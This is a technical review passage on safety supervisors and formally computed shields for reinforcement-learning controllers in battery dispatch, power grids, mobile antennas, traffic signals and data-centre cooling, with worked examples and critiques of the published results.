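A supervisor can avoid being left without a safe action if it intervenes before the outage. *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) describes such a supervisor for a much smaller system, a simulated household with a solar panel, two batteries and a connection to the public grid. The simulation used real measurements of consumption and solar output. Economic dispatch means deciding how much power each generator and battery should supply to meet demand at the lowest cost. Every minute, a controller trained with PPO set the batteries' power and how much power to buy from or sell to the grid.

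The safety limit required the batteries to always hold enough energy to run the household for an hour if it lost its connection to the public grid, an event called islanding. The required amount changed through the day with demand and sunshine, so the supervisor recalculated it from forecasts.

It does this by working backwards from the end of the hour. For a single battery without losses, let m(k) be the lowest safe charge at step k of the outage, d(k) the forecast consumption minus solar output during that step, and m_min the lowest charge the battery permits. Then

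m(k) = max(m_min, m(k+1) + d(k))

and at the end of the hour the lowest safe charge is m_min. Suppose the hour has three steps with net demands of 0.5, 0.8 and −0.3 kilowatt-hours, the last one negative because the sun comes out, and m_min is 0.34. Before the third step, the battery needs 0.34. Before the second it needs 0.34 + 0.8 = 1.14, and at the start 1.14 + 0.5 = 1.64. Simply adding the three demands to the minimum would give 1.34, and the battery would drop to 0.04 before the sun could recharge it.

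An upper limit follows in a similar way, because the household cannot sell surplus solar power during an outage. The full calculation uses 60 one-minute steps and includes losses and limits on charging power. For two batteries, the safe set is a region in a plane whose axes are the charges of the two batteries. Eichelbeck and colleagues describe this region with constrained zonotopes, a family of shapes that keeps the computation manageable as the number of batteries grows.

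Like Ledesma's later version, the supervisor then looks for the permitted action closest to the proposal. This step is called projection onto the safe set:

minimise ‖a − u‖² over u

Here a is the proposed action and u is the action carried out. The action u must leave the batteries inside the safe set, balance supply and demand, and stay within the equipment's power limits.

Suppose the battery holds 1.70, its charge at the next step must be at least 1.64, and the household needs 0.20. The controller proposes to take all 0.20 from the battery, which would leave 1.50. The projection instead takes 0.06 from the battery and buys the other 0.14 from the grid. This problem is a standard quadratic program, and the slowest calculation in the tests took 0.23 seconds, which is fast enough for decisions made once a minute.

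For the simulation, the supervisor needs a model of the batteries, with their capacity, efficiency, self-discharge and power limits. It also needs the limits of the grid connection and forecasts with a known maximum error. The model can be simpler than the real system as long as it covers everything the real system might do. It omits electricity prices because only the learned controller uses them.

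Eichelbeck and colleagues compared three versions over 50 simulated days.

| | Largest shortfall (kWh) | Mean daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a penalty for islanding violations | 0.67 | 114.34 |
| Trained with projection, islanding check off in operation | 0.40 | 121.39 |
| Trained and operated with projection | 0.00000006 | 122.69 |

A shortfall of 0.67 kilowatt-hours is enough energy to run a one-kilowatt heater for 40 minutes. The small remainder in the last row comes from the solver's numerical tolerance. The first and last rows differ in both training and supervision, so the middle row is a fairer baseline for measuring the effect of the check, which reduced the largest shortfall from 0.40 kilowatt-hours to practically zero.

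In the same comparison, the fully supervised version cost 7% more than the version trained with a penalty, but only 1% more than the same controller with the check turned off. Most of the extra cost therefore came from the more cautious policy the controller had learned rather than from overrides during operation.

These results hold under favourable conditions. The researchers generated the forecasts by adding limited errors to measured data, so they knew the largest possible error. Forecasts for a real household have no such limit, and a charge that the supervisor approved may run out if demand exceeds the forecast range during an outage. The model also leaves out line losses and reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that affects voltage but delivers no net energy.

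Malik could not simply adopt the projection, because it relies on continuously variable quantities and on the nearly linear behaviour of batteries. A power line is either connected or not, and flows respond nonlinearly to switching. But a grid supervisor could still prepare for outages, since Grid2Op's planning functions already allow it to simulate a proposal with one further line disconnected and reject the proposal if that loss would overload another line. Such a supervisor would intervene while more remedies were still available, but it would need many more simulations per step.

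### What grid operators use

Power grids have long used symbolic software. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) notes that expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists, remain common in grid automation. Newer AI tools for switching mostly leave the final decision to a person. GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch operator TenneT, recommends switching actions to manage congestion on the same day or the next (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*). *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* counts it among the first AI-based decision aids in control rooms and notes that these tools only advise. The human operator therefore acts as the supervisor and can decline any recommendation.

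Similar tools have spread beyond the Netherlands. NESO, the British system operator, found that software for optimising network layout was partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, though it considers the technology early-stage. Such software need not use reinforcement learning. In Germany, the *InnOpTEM* project is developing four approaches, one of which uses several learning agents, and sees them mainly as decision support for now.

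AI4REALNET, a European project whose contributors include RTE and TenneT, plans an assistant for grid operators. As Mussi and colleagues describe it, the assistant would watch for congestion, warn the operator with a stated level of confidence, and recommend changes to switching or generation. A second use case would move it from the simulator to a real grid, where measurements are noisy and sometimes missing, and the operator can supply information it lacks.

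An assistant of this kind has to warn the operator before it fails. Grid2Op has a scoring rule for practising this. At each step, the controller can raise an alert for any line whose loss it could not handle. If the opponent then disconnects that line and the controller fails, it gains 2 points if it had raised an alert and loses 10 if it had not. If it survives, it gains 1 point if it had raised no alert and loses 1 if it had. The large penalty for failing without an alert encourages the controller to raise one when in doubt, while the small penalty for needless alerts discourages it from raising them constantly.

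Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, has already moved from advice to automatic control, though for a different task. Its Optimizer activates control energy, the reserve power that keeps production and consumption in balance. The program began as a recommendation tool that staff hardly used, according to Steiner's company blog post *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid put into operation an automatic version that predicts how much control energy the grid will need and activates the cheapest offers. Operators regularly check the results. Steiner does not say whether the Optimizer uses reinforcement learning, or whether a separate program checks its choices before they take effect.

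## Filters computed from formal models for mobile antennas and traffic signals

The supervisors for water tanks and power grids predict the effect of each proposal when it arrives, whereas a shield does most of the computation before operation begins. For every state of a simplified plant model, a program finds and stores the actions that cannot lead to a violation, so checking a proposal later takes only a lookup. In a simulated mobile network, a shield raised the share of safe states from 76% to 81.6%. At a simulated road junction, a related method, the Petri net, prevented all conflicting green lights.

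### How to compute a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

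The engineer writes these rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G means "always", F means "eventually" and X means "at the next step". The rule against running dry is G(level > 0), and the wear rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it has to stay closed for the two seconds after that.

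Alshiekh and colleagues use only the part of LTL that expresses safety properties, which are requirements whose violation always shows within a finite time. For example, "the tank never runs dry" is a safety property because it is violated as soon as the tank is empty. The definition excludes requirements such as "the tank is eventually full", because a tank that has not filled yet could still fill later.

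A program translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads events second by second and moves between a limited number of states. For the wear rule, the states record the valve's setting and the time since the last switch. A forbidden event puts the automaton into an error state.

The engineer also supplies an abstraction of the plant, a second automaton that describes how the water level can change. It can be coarse, but it must allow every change in level that can occur in the real tank. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which matters only to the learned controller.

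Combining the two automata gives a safety game, which has 602 states for this tank. One player chooses the valve settings, and the other, the environment, chooses flows within the model's bounds and tries to cause a violation. Solving the game means finding the model's recoverable states, those from which the first player can avoid violations forever, whatever the environment does. These states form the winning region, and the shield permits an action only if every state that could follow is in that region.

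The resulting shield enforces two thresholds that do not appear in the specification. It prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second could raise the level from 94 to the forbidden 100. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

### A game with four states

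A simplified version of the example tank is small enough to solve by hand. The pump still responds to a command one hour late. An hour of pumping always refills the tank, and an overflow pipe removes any surplus, so only the lower limit matters. In an idle hour, demand either leaves the level unchanged or lowers it by one step, from high to low or from low to below the limit. The model has four states:

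| State | "On" can lead to | "Off" can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping (the pump will run in the coming hour) | Pumping | High |
| High (high level, pump idle in the coming hour) | Pumping | High or Low |
| Low (low level, pump idle in the coming hour) | Pumping or Breach | Low or Breach |
| Breach (level below the limit) | – | – |

The specification is G(¬Breach), so Breach is lost, and the solution works backwards from there. In Low, both commands can lead to Breach because the pump will be idle for the next hour either way, so Low is lost too. In High, "off" can lead to Low, but "on" leads only to Pumping, so High is not lost. From Pumping, neither command leads to a lost state. Another pass finds no more lost states, so the winning region consists of Pumping and High. The shield permits both commands in Pumping but only "on" in High.

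A supervisor with a one-hour look-ahead would approve "off" in High, because the level would still be within its limit an hour later. By then, no command could rule out a breach. Solving the game avoids this mistake because the solver continues until it finds no more lost states.

The worst-case game can also be too strict. If the pump occasionally fails to start, every state can eventually lead to Breach and the winning region is empty. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that uses probabilities instead. It calculates each action's risk, which is the probability of an eventual violation if the controller takes that action and the safest ones afterwards. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold.

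Suppose the pump is reliable and demand lowers the level in 10% of idle hours. In High, "off" leads to a breach only if the level drops twice in a row, so its risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and a shield with a threshold of 5% permits it. In Low, the risk is 10% for "on" and 19% for "off". Both are above the threshold, so the shield falls back on the less risky command, "on".

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If the controller orders "off" in High 100 times, with a 1% risk each time, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a violation budget. The shield tracks how much probability of a violation it can still allow over the rest of the run.

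### Antenna tilt in a mobile network

Mobile network operators can adjust the tilt of an antenna remotely. Tilting it down strengthens the signal nearby, raises capacity and reduces interference with neighbouring cells, but tilting it too far leaves some users without coverage. Researchers at Ericsson added a shield to a learned tilt controller. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (Nikou, Orlić and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the shielded controller, and *Safe RAN control* (Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the technical details.

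The simulation covered a city with 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users. In each cell, the controller can tilt the antenna up or down or leave it where it is. It bases this choice on the current tilt and 15 to 45 measurements of network performance.

In the interface, a network engineer selects a cell, chooses a requirement from a list of LTL formulas, and switches the shield on or off. The display shows the controller's chosen actions in blue and the blocked ones in red.

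Two of the formulas do not match their descriptions in English. One description says that signal-to-noise ratio, coverage and quality never degrade together, but the formula is

G(¬sinrLow ∧ quaHigh ∧ covHigh)

which requires all three to be good at all times. Another description says that the antenna never overshoots, meaning that its signal does not reach too far into other cells. The formula contains F(¬osHigh), which requires only a single moment without overshooting, whereas "never" would be G(¬osHigh). An engineer who relied on these descriptions would therefore enforce a rule that is too strict in the first case and far too weak in the second.

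### A plant model made from training data

Alshiekh and colleagues assume that somebody can write an abstraction of the plant. This is difficult for a mobile network, so Nikou and colleagues build the model from the controller's own training records. Each record contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The method works as follows:

1. Keep only the measurements that the chosen requirement mentions.
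2. Divide the range of each measurement into bins.
3. Use the records to build a model of how each action moves the network from one combination of bins to another.
4. Combine this model with an automaton for the negation of the requirement, and search for paths that violate the requirement.

The shield then blocks an action if it has a 10% probability of leading to such a path.

Dropping measurements keeps the model small. With five bins per measurement, 30 measurements would have 5^30 combinations, or about 10^21, while three have only 125. But dropping measurements also merges situations that differ in important ways. For example, two moments with equal coverage but different congestion may become the same state, and the model's probabilities for that state are then an average that may be wrong for both. Nikou and colleagues leave measuring how much this reduces accuracy to future work.

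The guarantee of Alshiekh and colleagues also requires an abstraction that includes everything the plant can do. A model built from training records omits any transition that never occurred in training, and such gaps are most likely for actions the learner soon stopped trying. The antenna shield therefore provides only an estimate of safety, and lowering its 10% threshold would not make it a guarantee.

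Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show how to restore a guarantee, at least with a stated level of confidence. They replace each estimated probability with an interval, and their shield assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. Suppose an operator tilts an antenna down 50 times in the same state and never loses coverage. The simple estimate of the risk is zero, but the upper end of the 95% interval is

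1 − 0.025^(1/50) = 7.1%

After 500 trials without a loss of coverage, the upper bound on the probability of a loss falls to 0.7%. In a model with many transitions, each interval has to be wider so that the 95% confidence holds for all the intervals together.

They compared the two approaches in six small test environments, including versions of the game Pacman. With small to moderate amounts of data, shields based on simple estimates often missed the required level of safety. The interval-based shields met it, but the controllers earned less reward until more data narrowed the intervals. In one environment, the smallest data sets left the intervals too wide to compute a shield.

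The safety figures are rough because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. The method sampled every action in every state from a simulator. A learner's own records seldom cover every state and action, so Ericsson could not simply apply the method to its existing data.

### Results for the antenna shield

For the requirement on signal-to-noise ratio, coverage and quality, the shield raised the share of safe states from 76% to 81.6%. The total reward rose 68.5%, from 24,704 to 41,622.5. Nikou and colleagues also report that the number of unsafe states fell 36%, from 994 to 639. By the percentages above, the share of unsafe states fell only 23%, from 24% to 18.4%, so the two comparisons probably come from different requirements or runs of different lengths.

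The increase in reward needs an explanation, because blocking actions cannot raise the highest reward that a controller could achieve. The unshielded controller must therefore have been far from optimal. Nikou and colleagues suggest that the shield kept coverage and quality at good levels, which the reward also favours. If so, the shield partly made up for incomplete training, and a better controller would gain less from it. The size of the gain is also uncertain. The published reward formula is

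r = −log(1 + coverage² + capacity² + quality²)

which can never be positive, so the reported totals must come from a different formula.

### A Petri net for a road junction

A Petri net describes which events can happen in which order. It has containers called places, usually drawn as circles, and the tokens in them mark the current situation. A transition represents an event and can occur, or "fire", only if each of its input places holds enough tokens. Firing removes tokens from the input places and adds tokens to the output places.

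Sachweh, Haritz and Liebig (2024), in *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, drew a Petri net for a four-way junction. The junction's eight lanes form four pairs, such as the left-turn lanes from the north and south. Each pair has one place for a red light and one for green, and all the pairs share another place, called Safe. The net starts with one token in each red place and one in Safe.

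Giving a pair a green light takes the token from its red place and the token from Safe, and adds one to its green place. Returning to red reverses this. While one pair is green, Safe is empty, so no other pair can turn green. If g₁ to g₄ are the numbers of tokens in the green places and s is the number in Safe, then every transition preserves the sum

g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ + s = 1

At most one of these numbers can be 1 at a time, so at most one pair can be green, whatever commands the controller sends. This proof needs no simulation or assumptions about traffic.

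### Tests with the net

The controller has nine actions: turning each of the four pairs green or red, and doing nothing. It receives the number of cars and the longest waiting time in each lane. A wrapper program checks every proposed action against the net and replaces forbidden ones with a neutral action.

Sachweh and colleagues trained two kinds of deep Q-network inside this wrapper. The plain version learned without information from the net, so when its learning rule looked for the best Q-value in the next state, it considered all actions, including ones the network could never carry out. The other version tried only permitted actions, and its learning rule considered only the actions that the net permits in the next state.

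They trained each version with 256 different reward settings and selected the best two. The table gives averages over 200 runs of up to 1,000 steps, except for the last column, which gives the highest average wait in any single run.

| Controller | Steps completed | Forbidden proposals | Average wait | Average wait in the worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, setting 1 | 999.9 | 35.5% | 7.24 | 26.27 |
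| Plain, setting 2 | 994.5 | 39.1% | 7.56 | 30.82 |
| Net used in learning, setting 1 | 1,000 | 0% | 6.56 | 25.99 |
| Net used in learning, setting 2 | 1,000 | 0% | 6.89 | 25.39 |
| Fixed cycle, version 1 | 132.7 | 0% | 17.22 | 62.63 |
| Fixed cycle, version 2 | 395.3 | 0% | 24.51 | 112.73 |

Sachweh and colleagues call the forbidden proposals constraint violations, but the wrapper stopped all of them, so no controller showed conflicting green lights. The study compares a net that only filters proposals with one that also takes part in learning. The second shortened the average wait by about 9% relative to the first. No run omitted the net.

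The wrapper replaced each forbidden proposal with a harmless neutral action, and the selected reward settings did not penalise the proposal, so for the learner a forbidden command was equivalent to doing nothing. The high share of forbidden proposals therefore does not show that the plain controllers were reckless. Alshiekh and colleagues predicted that an unsafe proposal can become part of the best policy if it earns the same reward as its replacement. Removing the wrapper after training would therefore be dangerous, even though the training went well.

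The learned controllers did much better than the fixed cycles, but the fixed cycles were weak baselines. With one of them, the simulation ended after only 133 steps on average.

### Shields that adapt to traffic

The net determines which lights can be green together but not which road should go first. Early shields for traffic lights also dealt only with forbidden signals. *Shield Synthesis* (2015), the paper that introduced shields, describes a program that computed one for traffic lights in a fraction of a second. When a faulty controller switched green directly from one road to the other, the shield inserted a step with both lights red.

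Later shields also account for traffic flow. In *Run-time optimization for learned controllers through quantitative games*, Avni, Bloem and colleagues (2019) computed such shields for learned signal controllers. The shields improved performance in traffic that the controllers had not trained for, gave priority to emergency vehicles, and avoided "liveness bugs", in which something that should eventually happen, such as a light turning green, never does.

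Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, added a model that changes with the traffic. Each junction has its own shield, which minimises the long-run average of

0.5 · |max(n, s) − max(e, w)| + 0.5 · c

where n, s, e and w are the numbers of cars waiting in the four directions, and c is a fixed charge for an override, or zero if the shield accepts the proposal. This shield accepts an unbalanced junction when correcting it would cost too much. It improves traffic flow but does not enforce a safety limit.

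The shield estimates how queues change by keeping a weight for every possible outcome of an action. After each observation, it multiplies the weights for that state and action by 0.3 and adds 1 to the weight of the outcome that occurred. The weights eventually add up to 1/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43, so the latest observation accounts for 70% of the estimate. The model therefore adapts quickly but is sensitive to random variation. Pranger and colleagues tried values other than 0.3 and found only minor differences in waiting time.

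Every 500 seconds, a program computes a new shield from the updated model. To keep the model finite, it caps the number of cars in each queue and raises the cap when longer queues appear. In one test, the caps started at 3 cars, and the highest reached 14. Shields with a high penalty for overriding the controller hardly intervened at first, because queues were too short in the early models.

In the first test, a controller changed the lights every 20 seconds, and after 500 seconds the share of cars arriving on the east–west road rose to 65%. In the second, a blocked highway in a simulated part of Helsinki sent traffic through side streets, and six junctions had shields. In both tests, the shields cut total waiting time by orders of magnitude. A third test used bus waiting times instead of queue lengths, without changing the controller. Buses waited less and other traffic waited longer.

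These tests provide little evidence about learned controllers. The first controller had a fixed cycle, the Helsinki controller was optimised for normal highway traffic, and Pranger and colleagues left deep reinforcement learning to future work. Almost any method that responds to queues would probably beat a fixed cycle after such a change in traffic.

### Who writes the rules

In the antenna system, the operator chooses from prepared formulas and a program derives the plant model from data. The operator needs little expertise, but someone else has to make sure that the formulas match their descriptions. For the junction, an engineer draws the net and specifies which action each transition represents. Sachweh and colleagues point out that many industries already describe their processes with Petri nets, so the engineer may have an existing net to start from.

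Pranger and Könighofer say that shields computed from handwritten models have seen few applications in reinforcement learning, partly because the shielding software was hard to connect to training programs. Their tool addresses this problem, but users still have to write a plant model in a specialised language, which can take considerable effort.

### How large a model can be

The junction net has five possible states: all lights red, or one of the four pairs green. A city with 100 such junctions has 5^100 combinations of states, but each net can be checked separately because lights conflict only within a junction.

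Antennas are harder to treat separately because tilting one affects interference in the neighbouring cells. A joint model of 21 cells with 125 states each would have 125^21, or about 10^44, states. The Ericsson system controls each cell independently, so a cell's model can only represent a neighbour's change of tilt as a random event.

How the controller is modelled also affects computing time. Avni and colleagues treated it as an opponent that might propose the worst possible action, while Pranger and colleagues modelled its behaviour with probabilities. With a cap of 9 cars per queue, or 20,000 states, the opponent method took 632 seconds and the probabilistic method took 0.16 seconds. With a cap of 10, the opponent method exceeded its 15-minute limit. The probabilistic method took 15.5 seconds with a cap of 30, or about 1.8 million states. The two methods performed equally well in traffic,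 but the probabilistic one relies on a correct estimate of how the controller behaves.

### When the model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues guarantee safety only while the plant stays within its abstraction. If the plant does something the abstraction rules out, the controller wins the game and the shield, taken literally, permits every action from that point on. A leaking valve that lets water into the hot water tank while "closed" could have this effect, just when the tank needs protection. An engineer could instead use the mismatch to trigger a conventional interlock.

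Errors in the antenna model are harder to notice because a missing transition or a wrong probability triggers no alarm, and the shield keeps using the old data to approve actions. The adaptive traffic shields correct such errors, but up to 500 seconds late.

The junction net does not model traffic, so unusual traffic cannot invalidate it. It can still fail if the engineer leaves out a conflict, such as a pedestrian crossing, or if a lamp does not follow its command. The net also does not model durations, although a real junction needs time to clear before the next green light. Sachweh and colleagues suggest timed Petri nets as an extension.

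### During training or afterwards

Alshiekh and colleagues distinguish two positions for a shield. A preemptive shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the controller's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. The post-posed version suits a finished policy because it requires no changes to the controller. If the controller ranks its actions, as one with Q-values can, the shield can select the highest-ranked safe action.

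| Component | During training | With a finished policy |
|---|---|---|
| Preemptive shield | limits exploration to safe actions | works if the controller can choose from a list |
| Post-posed shield | replaces unsafe trials | works without changes to the controller |
| Ericsson's plant model | training records supply the data | the shield uses the model to block actions |
| Petri net wrapper | replaces forbidden actions | replaces forbidden actions |
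| Petri net in the learning rule | changes the Q-values | has no further effect on the Q-values |
| Adaptive traffic shield | not tested | updates its model and overrides commands |

With a post-posed shield, the designer must decide what the learner records for a rejected action. A penalty teaches the learner to avoid the action, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still choose unsafe actions. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training, even if the learner was penalised for every override.

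## Operator-written constraints in live building and data centre cooling

The antenna and road-junction shields ran only in simulation, but several learned controllers have cooled real buildings and data centres under limits that the operators helped to write. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) covers the best-documented trials and reports energy savings of 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. The learned controller stayed within the limits about as often as the rule-based controller it replaced. The limits themselves caused much of the trouble, because some sets of limits left no permitted action and some individual limits were so strict that the old controller broke them too.

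### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand. They found this too laborious and asked whether the program could achieve similar savings without them. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the system that followed, which controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it works as follows:

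1. A program in the cloud reads thousands of sensors in the data centre.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The program drops actions whose effects it cannot predict with confidence, checks the rest against a list of constraints that the operators defined, and picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's local control system checks this action against its own constraints and then carries it out.

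The local system keeps its own constraints, so its check is useful if the cloud program has a bug or an outdated list. If the plant violates a constraint anyway, the system automatically returns to a neutral state, and the site's conventional rules take over gradually so that settings do not jump. Operators can also end AI control at any time. This fallback replaces the whole controller, whereas the supervisors for pumps and power grids replace a single action and then check the controller's next proposal.

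Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when the system started and about 30% below nine months later. Google had restricted the system to a narrow range of settings and expected larger savings from widening it. Because the comparison is with past performance, changes in weather or equipment may explain part of the improvement. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local check rejected an action or the system fell back on the site's rules, so the contribution of these safeguards is unknown.

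### Was it reinforcement learning?

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) declines to count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning until a public primary source establishes that it was. The system may instead have used predictive control, in which a program forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. Gamble and Gao's announcement fits either description and never uses the term "reinforcement learning".

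Luo and colleagues call their reinforcement learning algorithm "similar to" the one used earlier in Google's data centres. Many of them worked at DeepMind or Google, so they were in a position to know, though they do not describe the earlier algorithm in detail. Rawat accepts the later system as reinforcement learning, so if the two are as similar as Luo and colleagues suggest, the earlier one should count as reinforcement learning too.

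The term "reinforcement learning" is also used more loosely at Google than elsewhere. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, describes its work on a Google data centre as an application of reinforcement learning, although its title refers to predictive control. The safety checks work the same way whatever method produced the action, but the trials by Luo and colleagues are better evidence about policies from reinforcement learning than Google's result is.

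### Limits outside the network

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane, which supplies building management systems. They controlled the chiller plant at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In each plant, chillers cool the water that carries heat out of the buildings, pumps circulate the water, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors.

Trane's rule-based controller normally decides which machines run and gives them set-points, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. The learned controller, BCOOLER, makes these decisions instead, choosing twelve settings every five minutes. Conventional control loops still bring the machines to their set-points.

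The limits are in a "facility configuration", which lists the plant's sensors, actions, objective and constraints and is separate from the neural networks. It contains two kinds of constraint:

- An action constraint limits a setting directly. For example, a₁ ≤ 42 means that the first chiller's set-point must not exceed 42°F.
- An observation constraint limits a future sensor reading. For example, max(o₁, …, o_T) ≤ 45 means that a water temperature must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C) over the next T time steps.

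BCOOLER had to respect 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. It could guarantee that it met the action constraints because it only had to compare its own settings with the list. The observation constraints also depended on weather and on how people used the building, and the operators tolerated small violations of them. Luo and colleagues considered penalizing these violations but found it very hard to elicit suitable penalty values, so they used predictions to filter the actions instead.

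### The cheapest permitted action

BCOOLER first lists candidate actions that satisfy the action constraints. Even four values for each continuous setting would give about 10 million combinations, but the constraints reduce these to about 100,000. BCOOLER builds each combination one setting at a time and discards forbidden values as it goes, which helps it decide within a minute.

Ten neural networks then predict the results of each candidate over the next 15 minutes. They have the same design but start from different random weights and receive the training data in a different order. Each network predicts average power use and the highest or lowest value of every constrained reading. For an upper limit u, BCOOLER keeps action a in state s only if

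μ_c(s, a) + α · σ_c(s, a) ≤ u

Here μ_c is the average of the ten predictions for the constrained reading and σ_c is their standard deviation. Luo and colleagues set α to 1. The more the networks disagree, the further their average has to be from the limit. From the remaining actions, BCOOLER normally chooses the one with the lowest value of

μ_E(s, a) + α · σ_E(s, a)

where μ_E and σ_E are the average and standard deviation of the power predictions.

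The following numbers are invented. The water temperature must not exceed 45°F, and the candidates differ in their chiller and cooling-tower settings.

| Action | Predicted peak (°F) | Peak plus margin | Predicted power (kW) | Power plus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42.6 ± 0.2 | 42.8 | 410 ± 5 | 415 | permitted |
| B | 44.3 ± 0.3 | 44.6 | 385 ± 6 | 391 | chosen |
| C | 44.4 ± 0.4 | 44.8 | 380 ± 15 | 395 | permitted |
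| D | 44.7 ± 0.5 | 45.2 | 376 ± 8 | 384 | dropped |
| E | 46.2 ± 0.3 | 46.5 | 350 ± 6 | 356 | dropped |

Without the margins, BCOOLER would choose D, whose average predicted temperature is within the limit. The temperature margin rules D out. C has a lower average predicted power than B, but the networks disagree more about C, so BCOOLER chooses B.

In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, BCOOLER explores instead. It favours actions that might save energy but on which the networks disagree, because trying them produces useful data. These actions also have to pass the filter, so BCOOLER explores only where it predicts that the limits will be met.

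The filter resembles a preemptive shield, but it relies on learned predictions instead of a formal model. The margin measures only the disagreement among ten networks trained on the same data. If they all make the same mistake, σ_c is small and the filter accepts a bad action.

The filter is also not an independent supervisor, because the same networks rank the actions and predict whether they are safe. The building management system provides an independent check with its own safety rules, and can change an action before passing it to the equipment. It returns control to the rule-based controller if BCOOLER violates a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or finds no permitted action. An operator must then flip a switch before BCOOLER can take over again.

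### Three months of alternating days

Each trial lasted three months, during a change between warmer and cooler weather. BCOOLER and the rule-based controller alternated daily. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on each day of the week once a fortnight. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

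This design makes the 9% and 13% savings much more convincing than a comparison with past years would. The baseline was also fairly strong, because the engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers while preparing the sites. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the machines run close to capacity and there is less to optimise, so a midsummer trial might have saved less.

The evidence on safety is less detailed. Luo and colleagues plot compliance with each observation constraint for only one of the two trials. In that trial, BCOOLER satisfied the constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Three months was too short to test variants under changing conditions, so they never ran BCOOLER without its filter. The trials therefore don't show how many violations the filter prevented.

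### Contradictory and over-tight constraints

At some control steps, BCOOLER had no permitted action. Luo and colleagues traced this to conflicting constraints, some of which contained values that the facility managers had chosen. Constraints can conflict even when each is sensible on its own. Suppose one rule caps a set-point at 44°F and another limits changes to 1°F per step. If the rule-based controller hands over control with the set-point at 47°F, the second rule permits only 46 to 48°F, which is entirely above the cap.

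Ledesma's water supervisor always finds an action because it permits constraint violations at a penalty. When BCOOLER's constraints contradicted each other, it instead returned control to the rule-based controller, so the main loss was energy savings. Fixing the contradiction still took time, because Luo and colleagues had to narrow down which constraints conflicted and then ask Trane which of them were necessary.

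Other constraints left BCOOLER some actions to choose from but were too strict. Luo and colleagues regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rule-based controller. Several times, they found that the rule-based controller had taken actions that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed them. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that both controllers violated them. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax such constraints.

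Engineers could look for over-tight constraints before a trial by checking the old controller's logged actions against the new specification. A conflict may mean that the constraint is wrong or that the old controller was running the plant badly, so someone who knows the plant has to decide which one to correct.

The facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some of their rules were also complicated. One had the form

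t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) · (o₁ − l₂))))

where t₁ is a temperature and the other symbols are sensor readings or values set by the managers. A plausible reading is that t₁ may be at most 3 degrees above a target that falls as the weather gets warmer. Suppose the target is 50°F when the outdoor temperature o₁ is 60°F or lower, falls in a straight line to 44°F at 80°F, and stays there in hotter weather. With h₃ at 52°F, the limit is 50°F on a 70°F day and 47°F on an 85°F day. On a 60°F day it would be 53°F, but h₃ caps it at 52°F. An engineer who mistypes one of these values may not notice until the weather changes.

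### Drifting sensors

A correct limit is of little use if the sensor reading is wrong. When only one chiller runs, the sensor at its outlet and the sensor in the common supply pipe should show nearly the same temperature. At one site the two readings drifted apart, and the relation between them changed abruptly when somebody recalibrated the chiller's sensor.

BCOOLER learned to correct for one such error. The limit for the common pipe was 45°F, but a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the pipe. A set-point of 45°F therefore produced water at 43°F, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the limit in the pipe.

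This correction saves energy but becomes unsafe if a technician repairs the sensor. The same 47°F set-point then produces 47°F water, two degrees above the limit, until the networks learn from new data. Drift in the pipe's sensor would be harder to handle, because the limit applies to that sensor's reading.

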